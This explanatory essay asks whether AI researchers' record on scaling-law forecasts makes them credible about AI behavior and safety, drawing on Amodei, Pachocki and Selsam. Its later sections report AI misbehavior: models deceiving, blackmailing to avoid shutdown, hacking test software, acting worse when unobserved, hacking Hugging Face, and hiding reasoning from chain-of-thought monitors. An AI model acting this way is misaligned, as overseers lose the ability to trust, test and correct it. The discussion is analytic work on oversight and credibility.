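# Does accuracy about AI scaling make researchers credible about AI behavior and safety?

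## What did the scaling laws predict, and how accurately?

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the best-known scaling laws for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that error fell along a smooth, simple curve as computing power grew. The curve has been accurate enough for companies to plan very large training runs around it.

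Some of the paper's ten authors, most of them then at OpenAI, went on to lead AI companies. Jared Kaplan is now chief science officer of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei is its chief executive. They and others who trusted in scale early also speak about questions the formulas don't cover, such as how AI models will behave, how hard it is to make them act as people intend (alignment), and whether the technology will be safe or catastrophic. Listeners often give these statements extra weight because the speakers were right about scaling. Whether they should depends first on exactly what the speakers were right about.

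### Loss, perplexity and computing power

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers build the model by pretraining, which means running it over a vast quantity of text and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. A large model has many billions of parameters.

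Researchers score the trained model on text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The tester feeds in "I really like", looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and one hundredth gives 4.61. The pretraining loss is the average of these penalties over all the tokens in the test text, and a lower loss is better.

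Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats the two measures as equivalent.

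Computing power, or "compute", here means the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token of training text, or $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

### The formula of 2020

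Kaplan and colleagues trained a large family of models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Provided that the data were plentiful and the model was a sensible size for the budget, loss followed a power law in compute:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C_0$ is a constant that the researchers fit to their measurements, and the exponent determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, so a loss of 3.00 becomes 2.67, and another factor of ten brings it to 2.38. Because each tenfold increase reduces the loss by the same percentage, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and anyone can extend it with a ruler. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

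Similar laws held for model size, with an exponent of 0.076, and for data, with an exponent of 0.095. The compute law covered eight orders of magnitude. The details of network design hardly mattered. Varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely changed the loss.

The constants depend on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so a forecaster can't look up $C_0$ in a table. They have to train a series of small models with the same method and data as the planned large one, fit a curve to their results, and extend it. The 2020 paper offered no theory of why the curve has this shape and called some of the relations "especially mysterious". According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), the basic reason was still unclear five years later. Without an explanation, forecasters have little warning of where the pattern will stop, which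 matters for how far to trust the curve.

Kaplan and colleagues themselves concluded that their scaling laws had to fail at or before a certain point. Their recipe for spending compute added training data so slowly that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two laws crossed at a loss of about 1.7 and roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (a unit of about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations), give or take a factor of ten in the compute.

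### How the forecasts fared

The first big test came within months with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model used to fit the formula. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude and found only small deviations from the predicted curve.

The most impressive single result is the one for GPT-4. Before a run of that size a developer cannot tune the settings by trial and error, because one trial costs too much. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company instead trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with one extra term:

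$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

The exponent $b$ is negative, so the first part shrinks as compute grows. The constant $c$ is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is never perfectly predictable. OpenAI forecast the final loss shortly after the big run began, without using any of that run's partial results, and the actual loss fell on the predicted curve.

This is a real forecast, because OpenAI fixed the number beforehand and extrapolated a long way. It is limited as evidence because OpenAI both made and graded the forecast, showed the match in a plot without stating the size of the error, and did not disclose the compute or the size of the model. OpenAI also tested the model on its own code, a large and convenient set that the model had not trained on, and chose to measure loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures. These limits give little reason to doubt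 the result, particularly as other groups keep finding similar curves. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents, and nearly every study in the survey that fitted a pure power law in compute found an exponent near 0.05.

### What later work corrected

A developer with a fixed computing budget has to decide how to split it between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues favored the larger model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) summarizes their advice as saying that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Much of the field followed this advice. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and several rivals varied widely in size, but all were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

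The advice was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. They attributed much of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one fixed schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Most of the earlier models were also much smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

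Hoffmann's team then tested their prediction that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would be a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on four times as much data. They built that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

Their formula separates the two ingredients:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

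$E$ is the lowest loss any model could reach, set by the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. Progress looks steeper when $E$ is subtracted. By the survey's calculation from Hoffmann's formula, the loss above $E$ falls as compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of it. The more familiar figure of 11 percent comes from fits that ignore $E$.

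This formula also had to be corrected. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a published chart by reading the position and color of each dot, and refitted the curve. The formula's published constants did not fit the data, and they implied about 70 tokens per model parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The published margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The errors came from fitting software that stopped too early and from numbers that were rounded too much in the text. The original team confirmed the software fault. The corrected formula gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann's two other methods.

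The general shape of the curve held up in every check, but the numbers developers act on had to be corrected twice in four years. The 2022 correction is directly relevant to credibility because the paper that got the curve right also contained confident advice, inferred from the curve, that led several laboratories to build models too large for their data.

### The formula, the bet and the timetable

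People who say that someone "was right about scaling" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The scaling formula predicts that loss falls along a regular curve as compute grows. Expecting lower loss to keep bringing abilities people would pay for was a separate bet. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) traces that bet to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with a lot of compute have repeatedly beaten programs full of human expertise. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who argued that a model must grasp the reality that produced the text to predict the next token well. Loss could have kept falling as the formula predicted without producing anything useful, but the bet proved right. GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth of human candidates on a simulated bar exam,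 and GPT-4 around the top tenth. People who made the bet early deserve credit for it, but they were making a judgment about usefulness, which the formula does not predict.

The formula includes compute but not time, so forecasting when something will happen also requires predicting budgets, chip supply and improvements in training methods, none of which the formula covers. OpenAI's record of its own models shows how loosely the formula is connected to dates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Because that record plots loss against calendar time, it cannot confirm or refute a law about compute. On seeing it, Raschka remarked that the plot to have would be one with training operations on the horizontal axis.

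The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make a related distinction between two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version holds that error falls as a power law in compute. It is falsifiable because the next model's loss could land far from the curve. The strong version holds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They judge this version unfalsifiable in its current form because its proponents don't specify which abilities will appear or at what scale. Proponents can therefore count any new ability as support and explain a missing one by saying the model was not yet large enough.

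They add that the weak version is "uninteresting" on its own, because people care about loss only for the sake of what models can do. That is too harsh on a result that saves developers from wasting enormous training runs. But they are right that the impressive record is for the weak hypothesis, while most of the public interest is in the strong one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the scaling laws to claim authority. They recommend naming the ability and the level in advance, and a few researchers have tried it.

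### The predictability gradient

Forecasts are most accurate for loss, less accurate for capabilities, and least accurate for the dispositions models show in use. We can call this decline the predictability gradient. A capability is something a model can do, such as solve an equation, while a disposition is something it tends to do across situations, such as deceive, flatter or obey.

Scaling-law researchers were among the first to describe how a model's abilities can be hard to predict even when its loss is not. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, much as the smooth growth of an economy does not show which technologies drive it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) made this contrast its main thesis, arguing that loss is highly predictable while specific capabilities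 and outputs are not. Five of the 2020 paper's ten authors, including Kaplan and Amodei, also co-wrote the 2022 paper.

Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example is arithmetic. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. Accuracy was 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion. The loss curve doesn't show where this jump occurs. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to forecast than a particular day. They also pointed out that because users can type anything, some of a model's behavior stays unknown until someone happens to enter the input that produces it. When the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, players soon found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked.

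How common are such irregularities? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back over 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with falling loss on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extend. (The test was closeness to one simple kind of curve, so the other 61 percent are not all beyond forecasting in principle.)

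Some forecasts of capability have been more accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted scores on twelve benchmarks directly to compute, without using loss. Their forecasts for larger models were off by about two percentage points on average.

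That is good accuracy, but over a much smaller extrapolation. The larger models in this second test had at most 6.7 times the compute of those used for the fit, compared with a factor of 10,000 for GPT-4's loss. Both successes also depended on the smaller models already showing some ability. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and used ones that even its small models sometimes solved, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs that scored clearly above chance. Methods like these can predict how fast a known skill will improve, but there is nothing to extrapolate from when the small models show no skill at all, as was roughly the case with three-digit addition.

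Success at predicting loss does not carry over to capabilities, mostly because loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens. Surprises on particular tokens tend to average out, and any one ability affects only a small fraction of the total. Suppose that one token in a million in the test text is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty. The penalty on that token drops by 6.9, but the average loss drops by only about 0.000007. Kaplan and colleagues found that merely restarting a run from different random numbers shifted the loss by about 0.02, some three thousand times as much. A model can therefore fully acquire an ability without a visible change in the loss curve, and two models with equal loss can differ in what they can do.

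Developers also keep working on a model after pretraining. This post-training largely uses reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the outputs they want, and it has a large effect on ability. In November 2026, Ivanov compared models with freely downloadable weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He estimated that, with perplexity held constant, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as they did among the most capable open-weight models.

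The gap is wider for dispositions, because developers try to instill them in post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches a model, among other things, to be helpful, honest and harmless. Two companies could start from the same pretrained model, with the same loss, and by rewarding different answers produce one assistant that flatters its users and another that tells them when they are wrong.

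## How is that success used to support claims about behavior and safety?

The connection between success in predicting scaling and claims about behavior and safety is loose. Researchers known for scaling do not usually argue outright that models will behave well or badly because their loss fell as predicted. Audiences encounter the connection in four ways.

The most direct way to use this success is citation, where a speaker offers early work on scaling laws as a reason to believe the claims that follow. In juxtaposition, the speaker mentions the record and makes a claim about safety in the same text without connecting them, but readers may make the connection themselves. In attachment, journalists, event hosts or admirers supply the credential instead of the speaker. In extrapolation, the speaker carries over the method rather than the reputation, extending a line on a graph to reach a conclusion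 about danger or safety.

All four can be innocent. Borrowed credibility is belief that a listener gives to a claim on one subject because the speaker was right on another, beyond what the link between the subjects supports. A rough test is to cross out the credential and see how much argument remains. If the speaker has offered evidence that stands without it, the speaker has borrowed nothing, however grand the biography at the top of the page. (Listeners can still do some borrowing of their own.)

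### Amodei's essay of January 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes a forecast about timing, an argument about how models behave, and a judgment about humanity's chances. He supports the three quite differently.

Amodei's forecast is about what he calls powerful AI, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. To explain why it might come soon, he cites his record directly, writing that he and his co-founders at Anthropic were among the first to document and track the scaling laws. He adds that the improvement has continued for a decade and that, if it goes on, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He sees a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few.

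The credential is relevant here, because Amodei is forecasting the growth of abilities and has a record of expecting that growth when others didn't. But he claims more for the scaling laws in the essay than in his own 2020 paper. The essay describes them as the observation that AI gets predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". The 2020 formula predicted only loss, and particular skills improve much less regularly than loss does. Amodei is really citing the bet that lower loss would keep bringing useful abilities, which has proved correct and so lends the forecast some support. The case for a short timetable would lose little without the sentence about the co-founders, because he also offers evidence that doesn't depend on who wrote the papers: models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, some of the strongest engineers he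 knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI, and AI-written code was speeding up work on the next models.

Anyone can check this forecast, but the result depends on which version they use. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 advice to the White House, which expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In a talk at about the same time, Amodei said two, three or maybe four years. The January essay allows that powerful AI could also be "considerably further out". If it arrived in 2028, it would be later than Anthropic told the White House but within the range Amodei gave in the talk.

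When Amodei turns to behavior, he stops relying on the scaling record. He asks how likely powerful models are to try to take control, and he rejects two opposite answers. One is that it can't happen, because companies train models to do what people ask and nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner turning murderous. Amodei replies that models have already deceived, flattered and blackmailed people, and have cheated by hacking the software that tests them, which is evidence that doesn't depend on his credentials.

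The other answer is that models will inevitably seek power. On this view, developers train a model in many environments to reach many goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns to seek power, either as a general tendency or by reasoning its way to power on each new task, and it eventually does so in the real world at humanity's expense. Amodei objects that this mistakes a vague conceptual argument for proof. He also says that "people who don't build AI systems every day" badly misjudge how often clean-sounding stories turn out wrong, and that more than a decade of working with messy systems has made him skeptical of such theorizing.

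This remark is the closest Amodei comes to claiming credibility on a question of behavior. It relies on experience building models, which is different from having forecast their loss, and whether that experience deserves trust is a separate question. The remark also makes his opponents seem less credible without answering their arguments. If he had stopped there, readers could have weighed only who builds AI and who doesn't.

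But he then rejects the premise that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggests that a model learns a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing in its pretraining data, and that post-training mostly selects among them. This evidence is separate from the record of scaling predictions, and other researchers can test it.

They can also dispute it. One contributor to *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei calls single-mindedness a "hidden assumption" when the pessimists have carefully argued for it as a conclusion. If that is right, finding varied personas in today's models doesn't settle the matter, because the pessimists are talking about later, more capable models. Pachocki (2026), who works in the industry, raises a related doubt in *An Alien Mind*. He warns that alignment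 drawn from the better characters in the pretraining text may not survive further training. He argues that a well-meaning model rewarded long enough for achieving very hard objectives can learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts to fit the objective. Amodei and Pachocki both have long records of trusting in scale, but they lean different ways on how sturdy this kind of training is, and their records can't be used to determine which of them is right.

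### What the essay concedes, and the odds

Amodei calls training "more an art than a science" and expects it to produce a wide range of strange behavior, some of it coherent, persistent and destructive. He suggests that a model might learn to rebel from the many science-fiction stories in which AI does so. It might also take a moral idea to an extreme and decide to exterminate humanity for eating animals, or believe it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat everyone else.

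Some of his evidence comes from experiments on Claude, Anthropic's own model. After researchers gave it training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, Claude deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees. When they told it that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In another experiment, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had decided that it was a bad person. Anthropic fixed this by telling Claude to cheat because it would help the researchers understand the environments, a remedy they probably could not have derived from a loss curve.

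These concessions limit how Amodei can use his remark about people who don't build AI. If first principles are a poor guide to how models will behave, they are a poor guide for optimists too. He seems to accept this, since he describes misalignment as a real risk with a measurable probability, though he does not estimate it.

Yet Amodei does say that the odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully". He says this in the introduction, before any argument about behavior and shortly after the sentence about the co-founders and the scaling laws, so a hurried reader could easily take the scaling record as support for the odds. Amodei never asks readers to do that. Later he gives reasons for his optimism, which include training Claude on a written constitution of values, studying the computations inside models (the field called interpretability), monitoring models in use and publishing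 the problems, and passing laws that bind every company. These are proper reasons, so it would be unfair to accuse him of relying on the scaling record. But they don't establish odds of any particular size, and a reader who thinks Amodei has used his forecasting skill to calculate humanity's chances has misread the essay.

Nobody can check Amodei's claim that "our odds are good", because after a disaster he could still say that the odds had been good or that people had failed to act decisively. He also states a narrower goal, to train Claude during 2026 so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution. That goal has a date, but no rate that would count as "almost never" and no one assigned to judge what the spirit requires. He thinks that training a model's character generalizes surprisingly well to new situations, but adds that there is no way to know for sure.

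The essay also gives a reason to distrust tests of a model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, recognized that it was being tested in some of Anthropic's pre-release checks. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe it wasn't being evaluated, it behaved worse.

### Two realizations

About a year earlier, Amodei had kept the two subjects more separate. In an early 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, he said two realizations had led him to leave OpenAI. CFR's transcript is titled *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

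The first was about scaling. He and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic had measured trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and had forecast that the trends would hold for models costing $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion. He stressed how unlikely this had seemed at the time. The second was that the models were very unpredictable and hard to control. He compared training them to growing something rather than building it. He used the forecasting success to explain why the control problem matters, and did not claim to have solved it.

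His numbers follow the same division, covering AI's overall progress but not what a new model might do. He gave a 70 or 80 percent chance that the trend would bring models to the level of Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. He also predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, but didn't specify whose code he meant. He said nobody truly knows what a model is capable of until a million people are using it. Engineers can prove some properties of ordinary software, but they can't guarantee that a model will never do a particular bad thing, just as they couldn't guarantee it of a person.

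That is a very clear separation. But the audience had already heard Amodei's credential, because the council's president, Michael Froman, opened the evening by mentioning his part in developing GPT-2 and GPT-3. The introduction was ordinary and accurate. It also attached the credential to everything Amodei went on to say, including the part about unpredictability.

### Warnings

In *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, 2026, Pachocki writes that OpenAI "deeply internalized" around 2017 that progress comes from more computing power, after several projects had kept improving with scale. He uses this history to argue that progress will continue. Based on internal results, he also strongly expects that the current pace could be sustained until AI systems are improving themselves. This forecast is about his own field, but outsiders have to take his word for the results because he doesn't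 publish them.

On safety, he claims that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He supports this with separate evidence, much of it about chain-of-thought monitoring. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If developers reward only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive in training to hide bad intentions from its written reasoning, where a monitor can read them. OpenAI made this its main way of checking how its training had worked.

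Pachocki reports that the method is getting less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise much of this communication. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improvements in pretraining let them do more without writing any reasoning down. Knowledge of scaling is relevant to safety in this last case because Pachocki explains how better pretraining makes the method less reliable. Readers can assess that explanation without relying on his reputation.

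Pachocki also cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says the agents respected one limit, in that they did not try to manipulate people, but took other actions that violated the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them.

Outsiders with enough access could repeat OpenAI's tests of monitoring to check that part of the warning. The conclusion is vaguer because "much longer" has no date. Pachocki also acknowledges the limits of his expertise. He says that OpenAI's largest training runs are experiments and that the results sometimes surprise the people running them.

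A week later, a second OpenAI researcher went further in the *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. The statement names no author at the top, but Wright (2026) identifies him as Daniel Selsam in *'Runaway Industrialization' Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*. Selsam begins with his credentials: more than fifteen years in AI, early work at MIT and on the Lean theorem prover at Microsoft, a Stanford doctorate on neural networks that learn to reason, and almost five years at OpenAI, most recently on pretraining methods that need less data. He then argues that if language models become able to act outside human control, they will probably do something extreme and destroy humanity in the process.

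The argument has two premises. The first is empirical. Training gives models goals that nobody intended, and they often do extreme things to achieve them. The second is logical. The power to overcome humanity would give models many new and undesirable ways to achieve those goals. As evidence for the first premise, Selsam points to recent attacks by swarms of rogue agents, in which individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group. He says that even someone who knew every mistake behind the attacks would not have predicted that particular behavior.

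None of this depends on Selsam's credentials, and he was not an early believer in language models. He says he had expected them to mature into a bounded and harmless technology, as earlier approaches to AI had, so listeners who credit him with having been right about scaling are mistaken. He still thinks they learn far less efficiently than people do.

Selsam explains why his claim is unusually hard to check. He expects models to behave well whenever they suspect a test, because they increasingly understand their circumstances. He also expects researchers to invent measures of alignment, and scores on them to rise as scores on other benchmarks have. He thinks models may already have reached the last level of capability at which good results can be trusted. The worry is reasonable, and Anthropic's experience with Sonnet 4.5 supports it. But it means that bad behavior from future models would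 confirm his claim, while good behavior would hardly count against it. When observation can do so little to correct a claim, people rely on what they think of the person making it, so a list of credentials has the most influence in such cases, whatever its writer intended.

Amodei's own warning came between these two. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports him as saying on September 12 that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Six months from then is the middle of March 2027, but because the warning says "could" and "as little as", it would not be refuted if nothing happened by that date.

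*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. This is compatible with Amodei's position in January, when he said that the odds were good if people acted decisively, and that stronger measures would have to wait for stronger evidence of danger. By September he thought that such evidence had arrived, including a drastic acceleration since about the summer. His record on scaling was the same in both months, so it can't be what justified the change, and a listener who had believed him in January mainly because of that record could not have foreseen it.

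### Reassurances

These same researchers tend to offer reassurance as part of a warning. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits advances the company had long worked on. He adds that the difficulties with monitoring are not necessarily insurmountable. He doesn't base either statement on scaling. The comparison could in principle be checked by giving both models the same tests, though Selsam would answer that the better-scoring model may only be better at recognizing tests. The statement about monitoring is so weak that almost any outcome would be consistent with it. Pachocki also immediately qualifies the good news by warning that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outstrip progress in intelligence.

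Amodei offered a broader reassurance on November 30, 2026, in a sequel to his September essay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as believing that "it is possible to build AI safely" and promising that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He gives this belief as a reason not to pause development, along with the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states developing advanced AI first. He cites no track record of any kind in the quoted passage. The claim is also weak as worded, because it would be true even if success were unlikely.

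Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, reads Amodei as suggesting something stronger, that the right choices could make the risks very small without much international coordination, though he acknowledges that Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. Lifland thinks very small risk would take many years of slowdown, and he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. So the two disagree about how long this research will take, which the scaling formula doesn't predict. Someone who sided with Amodei because he had been right about loss would be treating his success with scaling as evidence about alignment research, even though Amodei himself had not.

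The reassurance closest to being testable is also the narrowest. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei discussed models that could lead an unskilled person through making a biological weapon, and thought that Anthropic's models might reach that level within the year. He believed the company could still release them safely by blocking a small range of dangerous tasks, at little commercial cost. One could test this by hiring people to try to get the forbidden help and counting how often they succeed. Amodei acknowledged that blocking these tasks would not be straightforward, since a user can pretend to need the answer for a university virology class and the model has to detect the pretense. His reassurance concerns one kind of conduct in one kind of situation, so it is much narrower than the claim that "alignment is tractable," which covers every kind.

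### Credentials that other people attach

People tend to overstate a researcher's credentials when they retell them. Selsam wrote that he had worked on AI for over fifteen years, across many different paradigms. Wright wrote that Selsam had spent those fifteen years helping to build the tools he was now warning about, although he had worked on language models for about the last five. The headline also leads with runaway industrialization, which Selsam had offered as a good guess right after saying that nobody can predict exactly what an unconstrained model would do.

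Headlines often present a researcher's job as their whole credential. Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on researchers who fear that safety is lagging behind, under the title *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, which makes their occupation the reason to listen. *an alien mind jakub pachocki warns us*, another LessWrong post, opens with Pachocki's title as chief scientist and says that he is "dropping truth bombs", then restates his points in the commentator's own voice. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, defends Amodei against the suspicion that he stirs up fear to protect his company's market position, describing him as someone "unusually close to the frontier" who feels obliged to say what is coming. That may well be a fair judgment of his motives, but it doesn't bear on whether he is right about the models, since a sincere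 person who works closely with them can still misjudge them.

Attachment can also depend on a speaker's position in a debate. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi links to a summary of Amodei's essay. The summary had three million views and presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. Amodei did arrange the argument that way, first rejecting the view that nothing can go wrong and then the view that disaster is inevitable. But being in the middle isn't evidence, and the middle depends on which extremes a writer picks.

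Sometimes the credential that journalists attach is the right one. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano now sees a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. The credential offered is an influential paper on AI safety that Christiano wrote with Amodei and others in 2016, so it lies in the field that the warning is about. (It also predates the scaling laws by four years. Amodei has a record in safety research of his own, and giving him some credit for that isn't borrowing from his record on loss.)

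In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) makes little use of his standing. He bases his warning on the recent growth of capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. He calls his own forecast of when AI research might become fully automated "extremely uncertain", saying it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He asks the world to judge OpenAI and its rivals by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

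### Extending the line

Arguments from extrapolation rely on the scaling graph rather than on a researcher's reputation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities as computing power grows. The 2020 formula predicts only a slow fall in loss, and nothing in it converts that fall into an exponential rise in general ability. Amodei is again betting that lower loss will make models more useful, but here he presents the bet as part of the law.

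Later in the same passage, Amodei says that the risks to cybersecurity are already here, that biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. He supports the first claim with good evidence from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had upset the security industry. He presents the other two risks as the next steps in a sequence. This makes some sense for biological weapons, because that danger depends heavily on what a model can do, and models have been growing more capable. But a model that acts against its developers' wishes needs the disposition to do so as well as the ability, and the line on the graph doesn't measure dispositions.

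By September, Amodei was calling exponential growth a "warning sign" and a reason to slow down, according to the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. The headline's inference is missing a premise, since fast growth is dangerous only if safety work grows more slowly. Amodei supplies the premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where the purpose of slowing down is to let the prevention of risks catch up. His knowledge of scaling supports the claim that AI is growing fast, but the claim that safety work is falling behind has to be argued from the state of alignment research.

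Scaling researchers also use small models to predict the results of larger ones, and people would like to do the same for safety. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he hoped that if someone was going to do something evil with "model six", early signs would show up in "model five". This is plausible for misuse by people, which he was discussing, because a company can monitor what its customers attempt. It is less plausible for a model's own dispositions. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models because it measured loss the same way at every size, but a behavioral test stops measuring the same thing once the larger model can detect that it is a test.

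## When does a record in one subject count as evidence in another?

Most people who hear Amodei and Lifland disagree about alignment can't work out the answer for themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. The problem is at least as old as Plato, who has Socrates ask in one dialogue whether an ordinary person can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a modern version, in which a novice who can't judge the subject directly hears two apparent experts contradict each other and wants a good reason to trust one over the other.

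Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what informed third parties think of them (as reflected in their degrees and positions, for example), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Most of these kinds of evidence are hard to use when judging AI researchers. Their arguments depend heavily on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice can't check, such as claims about what a model's written reasoning reveals about its intentions. Counting the experts on each side helps only if they formed their opinions with some independence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Many leading AI researchers have worked together for years, so their opinions may not be independent either. Degrees and job titles don't necessarily show competence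 in alignment. Financial interests could bias an AI executive in either direction, since the executive may profit from reassurance that keeps a product on sale or from alarm that makes it sound powerful.

A track record is easier for a novice to use, because a claim they can't assess when an expert makes it may become easy to assess later. Few outsiders could have judged OpenAI's method for forecasting GPT-4's loss, but anyone can see from the plot that the result fell on the curve. But Goldman defines an expert in a subject as someone with many true beliefs about it and the skill to apply them to new questions, so a record of forecasting loss by itself shows expertise only about loss.

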